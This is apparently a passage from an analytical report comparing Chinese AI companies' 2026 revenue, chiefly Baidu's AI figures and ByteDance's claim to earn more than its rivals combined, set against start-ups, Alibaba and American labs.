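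Baidu's cloud infrastructure revenue includes GPU cloud, in which customers subscribe to AI chips for a set period to train and run models. GPU cloud revenue grew 191% from a year earlier and 43% from the previous quarter, according to Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Baidu's three largest GPU cloud customers all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed in 2026, and one new contract was six times as long as the old one, according to a sponsored feature on Caixin's website.

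Baidu doesn't disclose GPU cloud revenue, but the growth rates imply an upper limit. Total cloud infrastructure revenue was about 0.8 billion yuan higher than in the June quarter. If GPU cloud grew 43% and accounted for all of that increase, its revenue rose from 1.9 billion yuan in the June quarter to 2.7 billion in the September quarter. It could have been higher only if revenue from the rest of cloud infrastructure fell. Most of the 8.2 billion yuan therefore seems to come from something other than chip subscriptions, but Baidu has not published a full breakdown.

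Baidu also earns revenue from Qianfan, its platform for model services, where outside customers spent 1,159% more on tokens than a year earlier. Baidu has also opened a marketplace for models, and more than 100 suppliers applied to join on the first day, according to Yang (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Once other companies' models sell there, the distinction between gross and net revenue will matter for Baidu too.

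Baidu's AI applications include the document library Wenku, the online storage service Netdisk, an office assistant called Dazi, and Famou, an agent that helps industrial companies plan their work. Many people used Wenku and Netdisk long before either had a chatbot, and a customer who pays Netdisk only to store photographs may still add to Baidu's AI revenue. Yang reports that the share of the two services' daily users who use AI features grew by 60.7% over the year, but does not give the share itself.

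Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has often argued that applications will eventually earn more than selling computing or tokens. Kuaima Caimei's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) contrasts this argument with a year in which Baidu's application revenue stayed flat while its cloud infrastructure revenue nearly doubled.

**AI-native marketing** is Baidu's category for advertising products such as agents, which can answer a shopper's questions for a business, and digital humans, which are computer-generated presenters. Revenue from these products more than tripled in the year to September 2025 but has since fallen. Baidu blames tougher competition and its decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term income.

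Baidu appears to count its AI-native marketing revenue as both AI revenue and advertising. Its online marketing revenue was 11.9 billion yuan, close to the sum of its traditional business (9.4 billion) and AI-native marketing (2.4 billion). The figures for a year earlier follow the same pattern. This overlap would explain why press reports put AI at 53% of the general business and advertising at 48%, which add up to more than 100%.

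If an advertiser moves 100 yuan from an ordinary search advertisement to one that uses an agent, Baidu's AI revenue rises by 100 yuan and its total revenue does not change. AI can also reduce advertising revenue, because fewer people click on paid links when Baidu's search engine puts an AI-written answer above them, as Kuaima Caimei notes. Baidu includes income from AI advertising in its AI total but does not subtract the income it loses from those lost clicks. Online marketing revenue fell by 3.4 billion yuan over the year, although a weak economy and the loss of 104 million monthly users from Baidu's main app must also have contributed.

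**Robotaxis.** Baidu runs a driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, which had reached 30 cities by October. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the September quarter, and fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose 170% from the previous quarter. Baidu gives no revenue for the service. The three AI lines add up to the AI total of 13.2 billion yuan, so fares must be either in one of those lines or outside the total, perhaps under "other" revenue. Either way, they would not belong in a comparison with ByteDance, because passengers are paying for transport rather than the use of a model.

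### Baidu's revenue on ByteDance's terms

Multiplying Baidu's broad total for the September quarter by four gives 52.8 billion yuan. The same calculation for the June quarter gives 50 billion, so Baidu was already well above ByteDance's 27.1 billion around the time of the July announcement. The table removes the parts of Baidu's total that least resemble a large-model business.

| Step | Amount removed (billion yuan a year) | Amount left (billion yuan a year) | Amount left (billion US dollars a year) |
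|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI-powered business | – | 52.8 | 7.8 |
| Remove AI-native marketing | 9.6 | 43.2 | 6.4 |
| Remove all cloud infrastructure | 32.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Add back outside customers' token purchases | Not published | 10.4 plus tokens | 1.5 plus tokens |
| Remove application sales that don't depend on models | Not published | Less than 10.4, plus tokens | Less than 1.5, plus tokens |

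AI-native marketing comes out because ByteDance's $4 billion appears to exclude advertising too.

Cloud infrastructure is the largest and most debatable exclusion. ByteDance probably left out most compute rental, but it has not confirmed this. Removing only GPU cloud would subtract at most about 10.8 billion yuan a year, unless the rest of cloud infrastructure shrank. That would leave Baidu with 32.4 billion yuan ($4.8 billion), still ahead of ByteDance. But that total would include more than 20 billion yuan of unspecified cloud revenue, which could come from ordinary servers and storage. It is safer to remove the whole line and add back the token sales, which clearly resemble Volcano Engine's business.

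Applications are also hard to classify because they include subscriptions to an AI office assistant, which are similar to Doubao's paid plans, as well as subscriptions for online storage, which are not. ByteDance has not said whether its $4 billion includes subscriptions, so even the relevant part of Baidu's 10.4 billion might have no equivalent in that figure.

The strictest comparison would use only Baidu's token sales, but Baidu has published only their growth rate, not the amount. Revenue from these sales grew 1,159% from a year earlier, to 12.6 times its previous level. If it started at 10 million yuan a quarter, it is now 126 million (about $74 million a year), and if it started at 100 million, it is now 1.26 billion (more than $740 million a year).

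Based on the accounts alone, Baidu's token sales could be even larger. If they are counted in cloud infrastructure revenue and nothing else in that line shrank, they could have reached 4.3 billion yuan in the quarter, or 17 billion a year. That is hardly plausible, since IDC expected all of China's suppliers together to earn 18.6 billion yuan from model services in 2026, and GPU cloud must have contributed some of the growth. Still, the fact that Baidu doesn't disclose the amount is not evidence that it is small.

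## Whether ByteDance earns more than its rivals combined

ByteDance's $4 billion run rate in July 2026 was probably higher than the combined run rate of China's four leading model start-ups. If Alibaba's sales of models and applications are also counted, the rivals were probably ahead. In Caixin's report, ByteDance compared itself with the other model companies in China without naming them, so whether its claim is true depends mainly on whether Alibaba counts as one of them.

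### Revenue of the four start-ups

Zhipu and MiniMax are listed companies and publish accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek are private, so their figures come from press reports and outside estimates.

| Company | Recognised revenue in 2025 | Run rate in early 2026 | Latest run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $105 million | $74 million (January) | $1.6 billion (August) or $1.8 billion (September) |
| MiniMax | $79 million | Over $150 million | $0.8 billion |
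| Moonshot | Not published | Over $200 million | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | Not published | Not published | $0.5 billion to $1.0 billion |

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew fastest. Its 2025 revenue rose 132% to 724 million yuan, and it lost 4.7 billion yuan, according to Fortune (2026). The run rates for January and August come from the research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), which draws on CNBC's account of the same research, gives a run rate of $1.8 billion, which it says Zhipu disclosed to investors. The higher figure may be newer.

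Zhipu's run rate in January was lower than its revenue for the previous year, probably because the run rate leaves out one-off projects. In 2025, Zhipu earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, according to Zhang Yaqi in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article about a study by the research group Epoch AI. Everything else brought in about 190 million yuan, or $28 million. Zhipu has since cut back these projects, which are expensive to deliver and maintain. They made up only 13.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so leaving them out made much less difference by August.

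Comparing Zhipu with ByteDance requires an estimate of Zhipu's run rate for July. China AI Map, a website that tracks Chinese AI companies, puts Zhipu's run rate from model access at about $250 million in March. Growth from there to $1.6 billion in August averages 45% a month, which gives about $1.1 billion in July. If growth had already slowed to 12.5% a month, the rate implied by $1.6 billion in August and $1.8 billion in September, the July figure would be $1.4 billion.

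MiniMax sells access to its models and runs consumer apps, including a video generator and Talkie, a companion chatbot. Its revenue rose 159% in 2025, according to China AI Map. ifeng reports that its run rate then increased about fourfold between January and August. If that means the run rate reached five times its January level, it grew by an average of 26% a month and was about $0.6 billion in July.

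MiniMax's revenue includes advertising, which ByteDance appears to have left out of the $4 billion. Zhang reports that advertising in Talkie accounted for 20.9% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. If the share was still the same in August, MiniMax's comparable run rate was $0.63 billion instead of $0.8 billion.

Moonshot's $1 billion run rate is consistent with its valuation, which ifeng gives as $50 billion in August, about 50 times the run rate. The company released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, so some of the growth may have come after the month that ByteDance used. The $1 billion figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit for July.

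Estimates of DeepSeek's revenue differ by a factor of two. China Money Network gives Rhodium's figure of $500 million and a valuation of $74 billion. That valuation is 163 times the revenue run rate, so the figure before rounding was about $454 million. Epoch AI's estimate is about $1 billion, according to Zhang. Epoch's estimate is for September, while Rhodium's may be for July, as its estimate of DeepSeek's gross margin is. Both could be right if revenue doubled between those months. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and its accounts should then show which estimate is closer.

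### The start-ups and Alibaba against ByteDance

Alibaba's model and application services had annualized revenue of about $2.4 billion in August. If Alibaba counts as a model company, ByteDance's claim is true only if its other rivals together earn less than $1.6 billion, and Zhipu alone had reached that figure by August.

This comparison is a little unfair to ByteDance, because its figure is for July and its rivals were growing quickly. The table therefore includes estimates for July. Alibaba's estimate assumes growth of 26% a month from 10 billion yuan at the end of June. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

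| Company | July (estimated) | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | Up to 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Start-ups combined** | **Up to 3.2** | **3.9** | **4.6** |
| Alibaba, model and application services | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| **Start-ups and Alibaba** | **Up to 5.1** | **6.3** | **7.0** |

Some figures in the August and September columns may be from a month or two earlier. Alibaba's 2.4 for September, for example, is its August figure.

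**Without Alibaba** in the comparison, ByteDance's $4 billion was more than the start-ups' combined revenue in July. Even if Zhipu had earned $1.4 billion and MiniMax $0.8 billion, the start-ups' total would have been $3.7 billion. ByteDance would have fallen behind only if DeepSeek was also earning close to $1 billion by July. The September total is higher than $4 billion, but ByteDance's revenue had probably grown by then too.

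**With Alibaba included**, the rivals together were ahead of ByteDance. Even without Moonshot's revenue, the other four would have earned $4.1 billion in July. The lead is narrow for an estimate this rough, but Moonshot had already passed $200 million a year, and including other companies widens the lead.

The combined total may count some money twice, because Alibaba also sells other developers' models. If half of its $2.4 billion came from such models and it paid the developers 30% of those sales, $0.36 billion would be counted in both their revenue and Alibaba's. Removing it would cut the August total from $6.3 billion to about $5.9 billion, still well above ByteDance's figure. The real overlap is probably smaller, because most of Alibaba's model revenue comes from its own models. The 30% share is also a high estimate, since Moonshot was seeking at most that much from American cloud companies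 for Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report that Zhang cites.

### Adding Baidu, Tencent and Kling

Kuaishou's Kling competes directly with Seedance, which is a good reason to include its revenue of about $0.5 billion a year. Together, Kling and the four start-ups would have had a run rate of up to $3.7 billion in July.

The total without Alibaba is then $0.3 billion short of ByteDance's figure, and Baidu could fill the gap. Its AI applications were bringing in $1.5 billion a year. If just a fifth of that depended on models, the total would match ByteDance's. Adding Baidu's token sales, which it does not publish, would put the rivals ahead.

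Tencent would probably have added little to the rivals' combined total in July. WorkBuddy's run rate in the June quarter must have been less than $100 million, given its growth since then. Tencent does not disclose its sales of models to developers.

ByteDance's claim to earn more than its rivals combined is therefore probably true if only the start-ups are counted, uncertain if all competitors except Alibaba are counted, and probably false if Alibaba is included.

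### How ByteDance might have reached its conclusion

ByteDance may have compared its July revenue with figures that its rivals had published months earlier. The early run rates for Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot on China AI Map add up to about $0.6 billion. Alibaba's executives had forecast in May that model and application services would pass 10 billion yuan, or $1.5 billion, in the June quarter. Together these figures come to $2.1 billion, about half of ByteDance's, so the claim would have seemed true even with Alibaba included.

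Such a comparison would have been out of date, because a company growing 45% a month more than quadruples its revenue between March and July. ByteDance has not explained how it calculated its rivals' total, so it might instead have used newer private estimates or left Alibaba out.

### Alibaba's lead on the broad measure

Semafor and the South China Morning Post both described ByteDance's AI revenue as the highest in China, but ByteDance did not claim that it was the highest on every measure.

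ByteDance leads on the narrow measure. Its $4 billion was about 1.7 times Alibaba's August figure for model and application services and roughly twice the estimate for July.

On the broad measure, which includes compute rental, Alibaba was ahead of ByteDance. Its AI-related products earned 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter, an annual rate of $7.3 billion. Alibaba published this result three weeks after ByteDance's announcement, but its March quarter results were already public and gave an annual rate of $5.2 billion. The newspaper's description was therefore wrong when it appeared, unless "AI" meant only models and applications. Baidu's broad AI total was also higher than ByteDance's, at an annual rate of about $7.4 billion in the June quarter.

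Comparing Alibaba's broad measure with ByteDance's narrow one does not show which company has the larger AI business. ByteDance would need another $3.3 billion a year, or about 22 billion yuan, from renting out AI chips to match Alibaba's June quarter. If Volcano Engine met its 2025 revenue target, its revenue from everything except model services was about 23.5 billion yuan that year. Unless that business has grown a lot since, nearly all of its revenue would have to come from renting out AI chips for ByteDance to match Alibaba. Much of it probably comes from ordinary servers and storage, so Alibaba would probably lead if both companies used the broad measure too.

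### The figures side by side

The next table lists the figures closest to July. Where a company reports quarterly revenue, the amount is the quarter multiplied by four.

| Company | Measure | Period | Billion US dollars a year | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Run rate on a consumption basis | July | 4.0 | Large-model business; probably little or no compute rental |
| Alibaba | Model and application services | August | 2.4 | Its own and other developers' models, and AI software |
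| Alibaba | AI-related product revenue | April–June | 7.3 | Models, applications and compute rental |
| Baidu | Core AI-powered business | April–June | 7.4 | Cloud infrastructure, applications and AI advertising |
| Baidu | AI applications | April–June | 1.5 | Documents, online storage and AI assistants |
| Tencent | WorkBuddy run rate | One week in November | 0.5 | One product, before payments to suppliers |
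| Zhipu | Run rate | August | 1.6 | Probably excludes one-off installations |
| Moonshot | Run rate | By August | 1.0 | No published breakdown |
| MiniMax | Run rate | August | 0.8 | Model access and apps, probably with some advertising |
| DeepSeek | Outside estimates | July to September | 0.5 to 1.0 | Mostly developers' payments for model access |
| Kuaishou | Kling revenue | April–June | 0.5 | Video generation |

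Adding up the whole column would count Alibaba and Baidu twice, because each has two rows. Even a total with one row per company would count some money twice if it used Alibaba's broad measure, because Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* describes China's AI labs as major users of the large cloud companies' computing.

### The $11 billion estimate for six firms

In November, several news outlets reported that six Chinese firms together earned $11 billion a year from AI, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes did not name the source of the estimate. Yeni Akit's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketlerinin geliri ABD’li iki rakibinin onda biri düzeyinde* (2026), a story from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, dates both totals to September.

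The original appears to be *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, a report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho that Epoch AI published on 6 October. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a page that lists the group's research, gives its main finding as about 10% of the two American companies' combined AI revenue. The amounts in Zhang's account of the report match those in the news stories:

- **China:** 4.0 (ByteDance) + 2.4 (Alibaba) + 1.8 (Zhipu) + 1.0 (Moonshot) + 1.0 (DeepSeek) + 0.8 (MiniMax) = $11.0 billion
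- **United States:** 65 (Anthropic) + 40 (OpenAI) = $105 billion

By this estimate, ByteDance earned 36% of the Chinese total, and its five rivals together earned $7 billion. EconoTimes' headline correctly puts ByteDance first among the six firms. But if Alibaba is counted among the rivals, the same figures contradict ByteDance's claim that it earns more than the others combined.

Rhodium published a similar total, $10.7 billion, three weeks before Epoch. It covers the same six companies and Kuaishou, according to ifeng, and uses figures from March to August. The six companies' figures add up to $10.3 billion, which leaves $0.4 billion for Kuaishou. That matches four times the revenue of Kuaishou's Kling in the March quarter.

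Both totals seem to include the $4 billion figure from ByteDance's own July statement, so they don't independently confirm it. Alibaba and Zhipu also supplied their own numbers, which makes about three-quarters of Epoch's $11 billion self-reported.

The reports disagree about what the total covers. EconoTimes wrote that the figures for Alibaba and ByteDance also included cloud computing and related businesses, whereas Zhang wrote that they mainly reflected model services. Zhang is almost certainly right about Alibaba, because $2.4 billion is the company's narrow measure, and a figure that included compute rental would have been at least $7.3 billion.

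Zhang reports that ByteDance recently raised its 2026 revenue target for Volcano Engine's model services to $4 billion, up from the 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) reported in April. A target of that size would suggest that most of the July run rate came from model services. But Zhang may have mistaken the run rate for a target, since both are $4 billion.

The $11 billion total also combines figures from different dates, since ByteDance's was two months old by September. If ByteDance's revenue had grown by 10% a month since July, its run rate would have been $4.8 billion and the Chinese total $11.8 billion. At 30% a month, they would have been $6.8 billion and $13.8 billion.

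### How to read the gap with the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic earned far more than the Chinese companies by any reasonable measure, but the ten-to-one ratio is approximate. Evli, a Finnish asset manager, cites Bloomberg in putting Anthropic at $65 billion in July and OpenAI at $40 billion in August. That makes ByteDance's July run rate a tenth of OpenAI's, whereas Huxiu's older figure implied a sixth.

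The two American companies also count revenue differently from each other. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price while OpenAI counts only the share it receives, according to an Epoch AI newsletter. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $70. If cloud companies kept a fifth of Anthropic's $65 billion, using OpenAI's method for both would lower their total to $92 billion and raise the Chinese share from 10.5% to 12%.

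Changing which businesses count has a larger effect. Alibaba's and Baidu's broad measures for the September quarter would bring the Chinese total to roughly $27 billion, about a quarter of $105 billion. But that total counts some chip rent twice, and a fair comparison would then have to include what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from renting out AI computing. The $105 billion also leaves out those companies' own AI products. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research publication Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June, after removing double-counted revenue.

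The gap in revenue between Chinese and American AI suppliers is much wider than the gap in use. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose between many suppliers' models, rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg data cited by Evli. OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market, and its users can switch to a cheaper model more easily than a large company can. Still, if a Chinese supplier charges a fifth as much per token as an American one, it has to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

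Consumers pay less too. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% of them (1.77 million) paid. That is close to ChatGPT's 5%, which is based on weekly users. But a standard plan for MiniMax's video generator cost as little as 55 yuan ($8), and Zhipu's chatbot subscription cost about 79 yuan ($12), compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus, Zhang reports. For MiniMax at least, low prices seem to explain more of the gap than a shortage of paying users.

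Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so other companies can sell the same model without sharing the revenue. Zhang reports that after Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August and offered it on OpenRouter at half price, other companies began selling access within hours. Twelve were selling it after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of them for less than Zhipu charged. In 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Zhipu's daily volume fell by 70%, even though total use of the model rose by 17%.

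On 16 September, outside companies also handled about 75% of the tokens for Zhipu's GLM-5 on OpenRouter and 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to EconoTimes. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. That share probably does not apply to the whole market. If it did, and DeepSeek earned $0.5 billion from selling access, customers would be spending more than $6 billion a year on its models, over half of what all six Chinese firms earn.

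Developers have begun to ask for a share of this money. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. A court might decide, however, that model weights can't be copyrighted. Zhipu has agreed to share revenue with Amazon, which added GLM-5.3 to its cloud in October.

Some of what Chinese companies earn from AI is indirect and appears elsewhere in their accounts. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* describes a Chinese market that depends on business use, cloud platforms and free or cheap services, while overseas markets rely more on subscriptions and direct payments for model access.

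A total based on model sales can miss a lot of the advertising revenue that AI helps generate, such as ads for short dramas. The makers of AI short dramas also advertise them on ByteDance's platforms, where they spent up to about 120 million yuan a day, according to an industry insider cited by Zhang. By comparison, ByteDance's large-model business took in 74 million yuan a day in July. Not all the advertising was extra revenue, since makers of conventional dramas advertise too, but cheap AI video has greatly increased the number of dramas. About 128,000 came out in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times as many as in all of 2025, and more than 95% of them used AI-generated content.

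Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax is wider in gross profit than in revenue. Rhodium estimates gross margins of about 65% for Anthropic, 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Zhipu and 18% for MiniMax, according to ifeng. At the run rates above, with $0.5 billion for DeepSeek and $1.8 billion for Zhipu, Anthropic's annual gross profit would be $42 billion and the three Chinese start-ups' combined would be about $0.8 billion. Anthropic would therefore have about 50 times their gross profit on about 21 times their revenue.

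China's spending on AI infrastructure is closer to the American level than its AI revenue is. Rhodium expects the spending to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, or 17% of the roughly $800 billion it estimates for American data centres. The Chinese total includes telecom operators and data centre companies, so it does not measure the six model developers' spending. But it suggests that China's AI industry has less revenue for each dollar it invests than America's does.

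### Why market-share rankings name different leaders

IDC and Omdia, another research firm, named different leaders among China's AI suppliers for 2025, but both can be right because they measured different things. IDC put Volcano Engine first, with 49.5% of the tokens customers used on public clouds. According to Alibaba, Omdia put Alibaba Cloud first, with 38.1% of the AI cloud market.

Suppose two suppliers each charge 1 yuan per million tokens. The first sells 60 trillion tokens for 60 million yuan. The second sells 40 trillion for 40 million yuan and also earns 100 million yuan renting out chips. The second supplier then has 40% of model use but 70% of AI cloud revenue.

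ByteDance's Volcano Engine earned about 1.5 billion yuan from model services in 2025. Alibaba's AI-related products earned six times as much in the first three months of 2026, mainly because they include compute rental.

Releasing open weights also helps Alibaba in a ranking that includes infrastructure. When a company runs a downloaded Qwen model on chips rented from Alibaba, the rent counts as AI cloud revenue, but IDC probably doesn't count the tokens.

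IDC's ranking also counts a token of cheap text the same as a token of video, which can cost hundreds of times as much. A supplier can therefore lead in tokens but trail in revenue from model services, even excluding compute rental.

Both rankings cover 2025, so they can't establish who was ahead in July 2026. ByteDance later released Seedance 2.0 and raised the price of its flagship language model. Zhipu's run rate also grew more than twentyfold in the first eight months of 2026, so shares based on 2025 sales would be a poor guide to the start-ups' position by the summer.
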